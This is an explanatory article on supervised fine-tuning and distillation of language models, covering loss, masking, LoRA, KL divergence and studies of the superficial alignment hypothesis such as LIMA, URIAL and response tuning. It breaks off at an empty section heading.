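# Supervised fine-tuning and distillation: training language models on question-answer pairs and on data written by stronger models

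## From predicting text to answering questions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. The model learns to reproduce these answers piece by piece. Developers use SFT to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In the early 2020s, people wrote many of the answers, but now other language models, usually stronger ones, write most of them.

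### Tokens and the base model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six open models, the larger of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Given some text, a language model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

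Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction was. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, its loss is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. The training program calculates how changing each of the model's weights, its adjustable numbers, would affect the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

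Pre-training repeats this step over an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-AI trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token. It has most of the knowledge and language ability of the finished model, but its training loss doesn't measure whether it gives users what they want.

The gap is easy to see in GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI was selling access to in the early 2020s. Fortune (2022) reported that when a customer typed "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", the system might well begin to write more requests of the same sort. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give similar examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to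 ancient Greece by writing three more story assignments. When asked what a list does in a short program, it wrote four multiple-choice options and no explanation. They picked the prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time.

These replies are quite reasonable as predictions. On a page of writing exercises, one exercise follows another, and in an exam the options follow the question. But web text also contains questions with answers. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point to the many sites made up of trivia questions and answers, and suspect that such pages explain much of a base model's ability to do tasks that nobody trained it for. A base model can therefore also continue a question with an answer. Users can make this more likely by putting a few worked examples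 before the question, which is called few-shot prompting. The people who judged GPT-3's output for Ouyang and colleagues preferred it with such a prefix.

### What fine-tuning adds

Supervised fine-tuning makes the answer the likely continuation even without the prefix. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but each training example consists of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Training raises the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of instructions, and is meant to help the model also follow kinds that were not in its training data.

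When a model supplies the answers, it is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student. Distillation means training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, either the text it wrote or the probabilities it gave to each possible token. Synthetic data is a broader term for any training data that a model wrote wholly or in part.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. This is called on-policy training because the model trains on what it has just written. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates the trade-off between RL and supervised fine-tuning with a student model that wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic problem. From the score, the student learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it mixed up the order of operations or made a mistake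 in the arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning gives a signal at every token, but the student trains on text that someone else wrote (off-policy training), so it gets no practice in recovering from mistakes that the teacher never makes.

Developers now usually divide training into three stages. Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computation. Mid-training continues with the same loss on more carefully chosen text, often in longer documents. Post-training is everything after that, mainly supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

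### KL divergence and LoRA

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. For example, if $P$ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is about 0.51 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)$ is about 0.37. Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first. It penalises the student most for giving low probability to answers the teacher often gives, so the student tends to cover all of the teacher's answers. Reverse KL puts the student's distribution first. It penalises the student for giving answers the teacher rarely gives, so the student tends to concentrate on one of the teacher's ways of answering. Fine-tuning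 on text sampled from a teacher minimises forward KL, because the average cross-entropy on such text equals the forward KL plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory and leaves a full-sized copy for each use. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. (The name stands for low-rank adaptation.) For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned model uses

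$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so that the model at first behaves exactly as before. In GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries; at rank 4 the two small matrices have 98,304 between them. By adding such pairs to only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file that they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and on their tasks the quality matched or beat that of full fine-tuning. It doesn't always. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 worked solutions from a teacher, LoRA at rank 32 ended 13 percent behind full fine-tuning on a set of competition mathematics problems.

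### From recast datasets to model-written answers

Instruction tuning began with data that already existed. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each to turn its entries into instructions with answers. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture to produce FLAN. To test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, they grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and tested each cluster on a version of the model fine-tuned without it. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

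Wei and colleagues found that the instructions themselves mattered. Models trained on bare inputs and outputs, or with only the dataset's name in front, did much worse on unseen tasks. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense and pronoun resolution, as one would expect, since most of these tests already take the form of text to complete. Instruction tuning also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because learning some forty training tasks used up a small model's capacity. That result seems specific to the period and the training data, since developers now routinely fine-tune much smaller models.

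T0, which Sanh and colleagues published a month after FLAN, applied the same idea to a smaller model with more varied prompt wording. Thirty-six contributors from eight countries wrote 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The fine-tuned model had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and matched or exceeded GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets for kinds of task it had not trained on. Training on more prompts per dataset also made it less sensitive to how a request was worded.

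Academic datasets are a poor picture of what people ask for, however. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of what customers used the company's models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. They hired about 40 contractors and built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set had about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors.
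2. Contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. The team trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model, with a penalty based on KL divergence for straying too far from the model of step 1.

Contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT to that of GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues tried the older method too, fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 collections. Contractors rated the resulting models below the model from step 1, which was trained on 13,000 prompts. Contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much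 the same way. The test did favour InstructGPT somewhat, because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts.

Step 1 took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and the version with reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but can do little to teach it new ones. The small amount of computation doesn't prove this by itself, but the idea lasted, and a stronger form of it later became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

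Hand-written answers are slow to collect, so in late 2022 researchers began having models write them. They did this first in Self-Instruct and then, in 2023, in Alpaca, a small model trained on a stronger model's output.

### Post-training in 2026

InstructGPT's order of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is now one part of longer sequences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a loop: a small round of fine-tuning on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning, a new round of fine-tuning on the model's best outputs so far, and reinforcement learning again.

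For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each went through supervised fine-tuning on data from its field and then reinforcement learning. More than ten of these specialists then served as teachers for a single student model. The student generated its own answers, and training reduced the reverse KL divergence between its next-token distribution and that of the specialist relevant to the task. This on-policy distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for the previous version.

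The K2 Team did supervised fine-tuning last. It pre-trained its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on about 1.9 trillion. The team then trained five experts by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and fine-tuned that model on another 330 billion tokens. The fine-tuning data came mainly from two models by other developers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The team did not check whether the solutions in the first 280 billion tokens were correct. For the last 50 billion, it trained again on only the correct ones. Fine-tuning took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training.

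The fine-tuning also eliminated loops in which the model sent one command after another to interrupt or quit. In a test of work at a computer terminal, 12.9 percent of its attempts after mid-training contained such a loop. Reinforcement learning had changed the form of these loops but not how often they occurred.

Base models have also changed since GPT-3. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training, some of it in the style of fine-tuning data. Mid-training included records of models carrying out tasks. These records were already in the chat template, the fixed markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. A model trained this way has had far more practice at answering than GPT-3 had, and is probably much less likely to respond to a question with more questions.

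The 330 billion tokens are still only about 2 percent of what the K2 Team's largest model had been trained on by then. What can such a small share of training change in a model, and what can't it change, however good the answers are? When another model wrote the answers, what does the student model learn from it besides the answers?

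## How one question-answer pair changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning repeats one small operation many times. A single training pair shows how it works: the question "What is the capital of France?" and the answer "Paris".

### From text to loss

The training program first puts the pair into the chat template. In one common template, the question's turn consists of an opening marker, the word "user", the question, and a closing marker. The answer follows in a turn with the same format, but with "assistant" in place of "user". The program then splits all of this text into tokens. Each marker is a single token that rarely appears in ordinary text.

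When people later use the model, the program builds the same sequence up to the word "assistant", lets the model continue, and stops when the model produces the closing marker. The model therefore has to learn the marker as part of the answer. Otherwise, it might write "Paris" and then go on to another question. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning program, warns that for some base models, users have to set the end token to match the template's closing marker, or answers may not end properly.

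Next, the program decides which tokens count towards the loss. It gives every token of the prompt the label −100, which the loss function skips. This is called masking. Here it leaves only "Paris" and the closing marker. The model still processes the question, and its predictions for the answer depend on it, but training doesn't push it to predict what users will ask. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the answer tokens (including the closing marker) and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the loss is

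$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The program already has the whole answer, so it can calculate all the terms at once. It scores the closing marker with the correct "Paris" before it, even if the model would have written something else.

Masking is easy to get wrong. Hugging Face's program masks the prompt by default if the dataset stores prompts and answers separately. If the dataset stores whole conversations, users have to switch it on, and the template has to mark which parts the assistant wrote. Otherwise the model also trains on the user messages in those conversations. In the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, one contributor points out that a run can finish normally with the loss on the wrong tokens, and so prefers separate prompts and answers. For reasoning models, the answer usually includes the reasoning, placed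 between two markers before the final reply. The loss then covers the reasoning too, and since the reasoning is often much longer than the reply, most of the loss comes from it.

### The push on one token

At each position, the model produces a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

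If $c$ is the correct token, the loss at this position is $-\log p_c$, which equals $-z_c + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is very simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. Training moves against the gradient, so the correct token's logit rises in proportion to $1-p_c$, and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's probability.

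Suppose that after the question the base model gives a probability of 0.60 to the start of another question, 0.30 to "Paris" and 0.10 to the rest, treated here as a single token. A step of size 1 on the logits has this effect:

| | Another question | "Paris" | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.60 | −0.70 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |
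| Probability after | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The loss falls from 1.20 to 0.53. A second step would raise the probability of "Paris" to about 0.74 and a third to about 0.81, with smaller gains because the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves.

The result depends heavily on the correct token's starting probability. If "Paris" had a probability of only 0.001 and a single wrong token had nearly all the rest, the same step would raise "Paris" to only about 0.007, even though the push would be almost as strong as possible. One step can make a fairly likely answer the most likely one, but it leaves a very unlikely answer unlikely.

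*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from a slightly more general case, in which the training data form a distribution over possible next tokens. The target probability for each token is then its share of the data. If half the examples answered "Paris" and half "Lyon", the average gradient would be zero once the model gave each a probability of 0.5, and further training would not make either answer more likely than the other.

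### Shared weights

The table moves the logits directly, which real training can't do. The program changes the weights, and the same weights also produce the predictions for every other prompt. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how a step on one example changes predictions on others. For a single token, their approximation for the effect on another prompt $x'$ of training on the pair $(x, y)$ is

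$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's distribution over next tokens and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. $G$ is the gradient from the table. $K$ measures how similar the two prompts are to the model, in the sense that a change of weights that moves the logits for one also moves them for the other. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probability. If $K$ is close to zero, training on $x$ leaves the predictions for $x'$ more or less alone. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), $K$ stays fairly stable during training, while $G$ sets the strength and direction of the change. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula to only the first token of the response, because the later tokens depend heavily on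 it.

For example, a training step on a picture of a 4 also makes a classifier of handwritten digits more likely to label a picture of a 9 as a 4, since the two look alike.

Similarly, a step on the French pair should make the model less likely to reply to "What is the capital of Peru?" with another question, because both questions end with the same template markers and ask for the same kind of thing. The step probably also makes the wrong answer "Paris" slightly more likely. An example with the answer "Lima" pushes "Paris" back down, but no example pushes the model back towards replying with another question.

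So every example pushes the model in the same direction on the features they all share: the turn markers, the end-of-answer token, the tone and the layout. With 1,000 examples and ten passes over them, the model trains on the end-of-answer token 10,000 times. If a fact appears in only one example, the model trains on it ten times. Consistent with this, *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) reports that models learn facts stably but slowly, and comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning find the largest shifts in stylistic words.

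Recurring patterns in the training answers can even override the prompt. In Hugging Face's sample output, the prompt asks for the capital of France in one word, and the fine-tuned model replies with a full sentence. This is only one reply from a very small model, but most of its training answers were probably full sentences.

### How many steps, and how large

An epoch is one pass over the whole dataset. The program usually averages the gradients of a batch of examples before it changes the weights. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of typical numbers. It reports more than 1,000 runs that fine-tuned twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on ten datasets. Most runs used 1,000 examples, and all used ten epochs. Full fine-tuning used batches of 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, chosen after trying 96 combinations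 of settings. With these settings, a run on 1,000 examples makes only about 310 updates to the weights. Runs on 1,000 examples took about half an hour on average.

Developers tend to use smaller learning rates for larger models. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI tried five learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$, and $4\times10^{-6}$ worked best. Developers agree less about the learning rate for LoRA. Hugging Face suggests about $10^{-4}$ because LoRA trains only new parameters. Harada and colleagues considered $10^{-4}$ but chose $2\times10^{-6}$, which is fifty times lower.

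The number of examples varies even more. For three of their models, Harada and colleagues compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 and found no consistent gain in accuracy from the larger set. They also mapped their fine-tuned models by the probabilities each assigned to a fixed set of test items. The models clustered by base model and hardly at all by training data. Over ten epochs, runs on different datasets moved towards a common region of the map, as one would expect if the recurring parts of the examples cause most of the change in the model. However, distances on such maps are only a rough guide to how much models differ.

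Those datasets consist mostly of short answers, whereas the 330 billion tokens that the K2 Team used for its largest model include long solutions and records of agents at work. *Olmo 3* (2025) lies somewhere in between. The Allen Institute fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on model-written examples with long reasoning, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applied reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning brought the model close to its final score in mathematics but left a lot of room for improvement in following instructions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 95.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 96.1 after all three stages. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score rose from 37.0 to 47.6 over the same stages, and a longer run of reinforcement learning raised it to 68.1.

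### Which layers change

Each layer of a language model modifies the list of numbers that represents a token, and after the last layer the model turns this list into logits. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with versions whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. In the largest model, the two versions' representations stayed nearly identical through the first 56 of 64 layers, with a similarity above 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the same structure, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. In a 13-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned themselves, the weights also changed most near the output, about twice as much as in the early layers.

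Training only the last layers nevertheless worked badly. Zhao and colleagues divided the layers into five equal blocks and added LoRA matrices to some blocks, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.5 percent of the problems with LoRA matrices in one of the inner blocks, compared with 28 percent when they were spread over all layers. The 1-billion-parameter model solved 13.5 percent when only the block nearest the output was trained, compared with 19 percent for all layers. Training only the block nearest the input also worked badly.

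The exact margins are doubtful. With additions in all layers, the 32-billion-parameter model solved only 29 percent of the problems, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter one, so it probably scored far below what better training could have achieved. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models, but in their main example this changed scores by only one to three questions in a thousand. The LoRA experiment is better evidence than the swaps, and they found the same advantage for middle layers on a test of recognising toxic text.

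Harada and colleagues correlated how far each layer's weights moved in a training run with how much the model's accuracy improved. Weights in layers closer to the output moved more, but the correlation was strongest about 60 percent of the way from input to output.

In both studies, the largest changes were near the output, but the changes that helped most were in the middle layers. The studies' summaries seem to conflict because one emphasizes the sensitivity of the final layers and the other the importance of the middle layers. One possible reason for the shared pattern is that every run has to change the last layers to produce a new format, whether or not the model gets better at the task, so the size of that change would be a poor indicator of success. The correlation doesn't prove that changes in the middle layers cause the gains, because a dataset that suits a model might produce both.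 The LoRA experiment does test cause and effect, but on only a few benchmarks.

### Familiar data work better

Harada and colleagues also looked for properties of a dataset that predict whether it will help. The best predictor was its perplexity under the base model, which is the exponential of the average loss per token before fine-tuning. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. For many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity led to larger gains. The length of the examples predicted gains only modestly, and similarity in content between the training data and the test hardly predicted them at all (the correlation was 0.11, not statistically significant).

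Low perplexity means small gradients, so the model changes least on data it already predicts well. This helps because the fine-tuned model also has to keep what it learned in pre-training. Unfamiliar text produces large gradients on many tokens at once, including ones that have nothing to do with whether the answer is good. Because the same weights are used for every prompt, these updates also change how the model responds to other prompts. Familiar text can shift the model towards answering without changing much else.

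The evidence comes from ten datasets that differ in many other ways, so perplexity may partly be a proxy for one of those differences. The FLAN data, whose answers are often very short, made models worse at most tasks. Alpaca and UltraChat, two sets of model-written answers, helped fairly consistently. LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples written mostly by people, helped less.

### Examples the model fails to learn

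A model can reach a low overall training loss without learning every example. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, fine-tuned models until the training loss levelled off, then tested them on their own training data. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer listed among plausible wrong ones. An example counted as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, which with five attempts means never. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3 percent of the examples were unlearned. Some of these failures may come from the switch to multiple choice, since the models had been trained to write answers rather than choose them.

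Xue and colleagues sorted the failures by cause and tried a remedy for each:

| Cause | Share of failures | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the knowledge that the example needs | 18.7% | More pre-training on background documents |
| The base model confidently prefers a different answer | 13.2% | More pre-training on verified information |
| Examples in the dataset contradict each other | 14.1% | Delete wrong examples and keep conflicting ones in separate batches |
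| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | 17.4% | Shuffle the data and repeat examples from sets where accuracy drops |
| Rare or complex examples get too little training | 14.6% | Add epochs until results on held-out data stop improving |

The shares add up to 78 percent, so about a fifth of the failures have no cause assigned.

Most of these causes follow from how a single training step works. If the base model lacks a fact or strongly prefers another answer, the correct token starts at a very low probability, and even a large update raises it only slightly. Contradictory examples push the same logits in opposite directions. Later examples can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones because all examples share the same weights. When Xue and colleagues trained on summarisation data in a fixed order, the model's summaries scored 0.41 for overlap with the reference on the first tenth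 of the data and 0.61 on the last tenth. Shuffling and repeating the data raised the score on the first tenth to 0.53, with almost no drop on the last tenth.

Training for more epochs helped very little where the base model lacked the knowledge. On a set of medical exam questions, a measure of how much missing knowledge the model had learned rose from 65.3 to 66.8 percent when training went from two epochs to ten. It rose to 82.1 percent with additional pre-training on related documents, followed by the same fine-tuning. The remedies for the other four causes raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points.

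Such gaps are probably common. Xue and colleagues searched OLMo 2's pre-training text for the content of 35,000 fine-tuning examples and had a GPT model judge the matches. The GPT model found no matching content for 19.3 percent of the examples and contradictory content for 14.5 percent. The search covered only the most relevant passages, so some of the missing knowledge may have been elsewhere in the text.

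Further pre-training to fill the gaps made the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 worse on all six general benchmarks in the comparison. Its scores fell by 1.2 percent on a set of reasoning tasks and by 8.1 percent on a multilingual knowledge test. Xue and colleagues suggest that the losses may be temporary and that more fine-tuning could repair them, but they didn't test this.

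## What changes: format, style and access to existing skills

The features that all training answers share, such as turn markers, tone and layout, get far more training than any single fact. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper led from Meta AI, made a much broader claim about all training after pre-training. It proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Web text contains quarrels, exam papers, adverts and helpful answers, and on this view later training mostly picks out the helpful answers. The paper called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues still described it as a dominant view of supervised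 fine-tuning.

### A thousand examples

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a good base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection of instructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They chose widely varied prompts and answers written in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. For example, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or shorter than 1,200 characters.

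Crowd workers then compared answers to 300 prompts from the resulting model, LIMA, and from other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These were the April 2023 versions of those models. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples.

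When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat. Filtering the examples for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding a few examples of a new format also made a large difference. The team's LIMA model, trained only on single questions and answers, failed in 15 of 42 turns of longer conversations. After the team added 30 conversations to the training data, a new version failed in 1 of 46 turns. Thirty examples are very few for learning to hold a conversation, so the model probably had most of that ability already.

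The evidence is narrower than the claim, because the test prompts were mostly requests for things like advice, recipes and stories, and the judges chose the answer they liked better. Such a comparison shows differences in style well but is a poor test of whether a model can solve hard problems. In benchmark tests by Harada and colleagues, the same 1,000 examples helped smaller models less than the Alpaca dataset did.

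### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, directly examined how fine-tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had a fine-tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token.

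When Llama-2-7B was compared with its chat version, the base model ranked the chat version's token first at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. Tokens outside the base model's top three, called shifted tokens, made up 5 to 7 percent of the total in each of three pairs of models. Two of the three fine-tuned models had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. The shifted tokens were mostly words that shape an answer or refuse a request, such as "However", "Here", "To" and "cannot". Words that carried the information were mostly unshifted. In one example, the base model also ranked the answer's key word, "Chihuahua", first. The base and chat models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

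This suggested that a base model needs little more than a suitable prompt to answer like an assistant. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, made up of general instructions and three sample answers in the style of an assistant. They put it before each question and did not change the model's weights. GPT models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Llama-2-70B averaged 3.33 with a simple template and 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for its official chat version. Mistral-7B with URIAL also beat its fine-tuned version, by 4.63 to 4.44. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its chat version's 4.47.

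The token counts understate the change, because at every position the base model continues an answer that the fine-tuned model has written up to that point. On its own, the base model might have gone wrong at the first token and never recovered. At a rate of 6 percent, a 200-token answer has 12 places where the base model would probably have written something else, and each could change everything after it. Lin and colleagues also expected that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might still need fine-tuning.

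Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, arguing that a change affecting few tokens is not necessarily simple. For example, a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

### Training on answers without questions

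Hewitt and colleagues then showed that the change can still be simple. They replaced every instruction in the LIMA data with an empty string and trained on the answers alone, a method they called response tuning. The training data contained examples of good answers but no information about which request each one answered.

The response-tuned models still followed instructions. A language model compared their answers with those of the same base models after normal instruction tuning, so a 50 percent win rate would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3 percent of comparisons after response tuning and 2.4 percent before, while OLMo-7B won 43.7 percent after and 4.7 percent before. OLMo-7B is the more convincing case because its developers didn't deliberately include instruction data in pre-training, whereas nobody outside Meta can be sure about Llama-2.

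Their explanation starts from base models' existing ability to match answers to instructions. They took pairs of instructions, gave a model one of them, and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the other instruction's answer. Base Llama-2-7B did so for 80.4 percent of pairs, and the instruction-tuned version for 77.4 percent. But the base model gives an even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another request. If training makes all answers more probable, the right one can become the most probable response.

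Even the right kind of answer turned out to be unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on a single narrow task and then gave them general instructions:

| Training data for Llama-2-7B | Win rate against instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% |

A model trained only on poems still answered some questions in prose, such as how the US states got their names. The mathematics model also answered general questions in prose, though it often ended with four hash signs and a number, as the answers in its training data did. The chess model, however, replied to nearly everything with a chess game.

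Finally, they wrote three rules by hand to adjust the base model's probabilities during generation. One rule slowly raised the probability of ending the answer, another changed the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, and the third penalised repetition. With no training, Llama-2-7B then won 24.4 percent of comparisons. That is well short of half, and many of the answers were coherent but not very good. But the rules did about as well as the best of the narrow datasets, even though they contain no information about any subject.

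### Scores that keep rising

All of these tests ask whether a model behaves like an assistant. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tasks with answers that can be checked. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for school mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising with the number of examples $D$ and closely followed a power law:

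$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, the fitted values are $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The curve gives a score of about 36 percent after 100 examples, 48 percent after 1,000 and 62 percent after 7,500, the full training set. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35. The gain depends a lot on the task. For the same model on coding, $b$ is 23.43, and ten times the data multiplies the score by only about 1.1. The law cannot hold indefinitely, since the mathematics curve would pass 100 percent at around 280,000 examples.

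To find out what was improving, they had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, as expected under the hypothesis, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full dataset. In a later summary, Raghavendra describes the same two phases: a little fine-tuning teaches the model to work in steps, and more fine-tuning makes those steps correct more often, though each further gain takes more data.

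They also showed that preference tests can be badly misleading. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3-8B, one on the LIMA data and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the test problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24 percent. The LIMA version's answers looked more like a chatbot's, even though most of them were wrong. Zhou and colleagues relied on the same kind of comparison, so this result considerably weakens their original evidence.

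Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results refute the idea that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best score, but they don't show that fine-tuning created the ability to reason. The curve would look the same if the model could already solve a kind of problem one time in three and fine-tuning raised that to two times in three.

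### Training only the output layer

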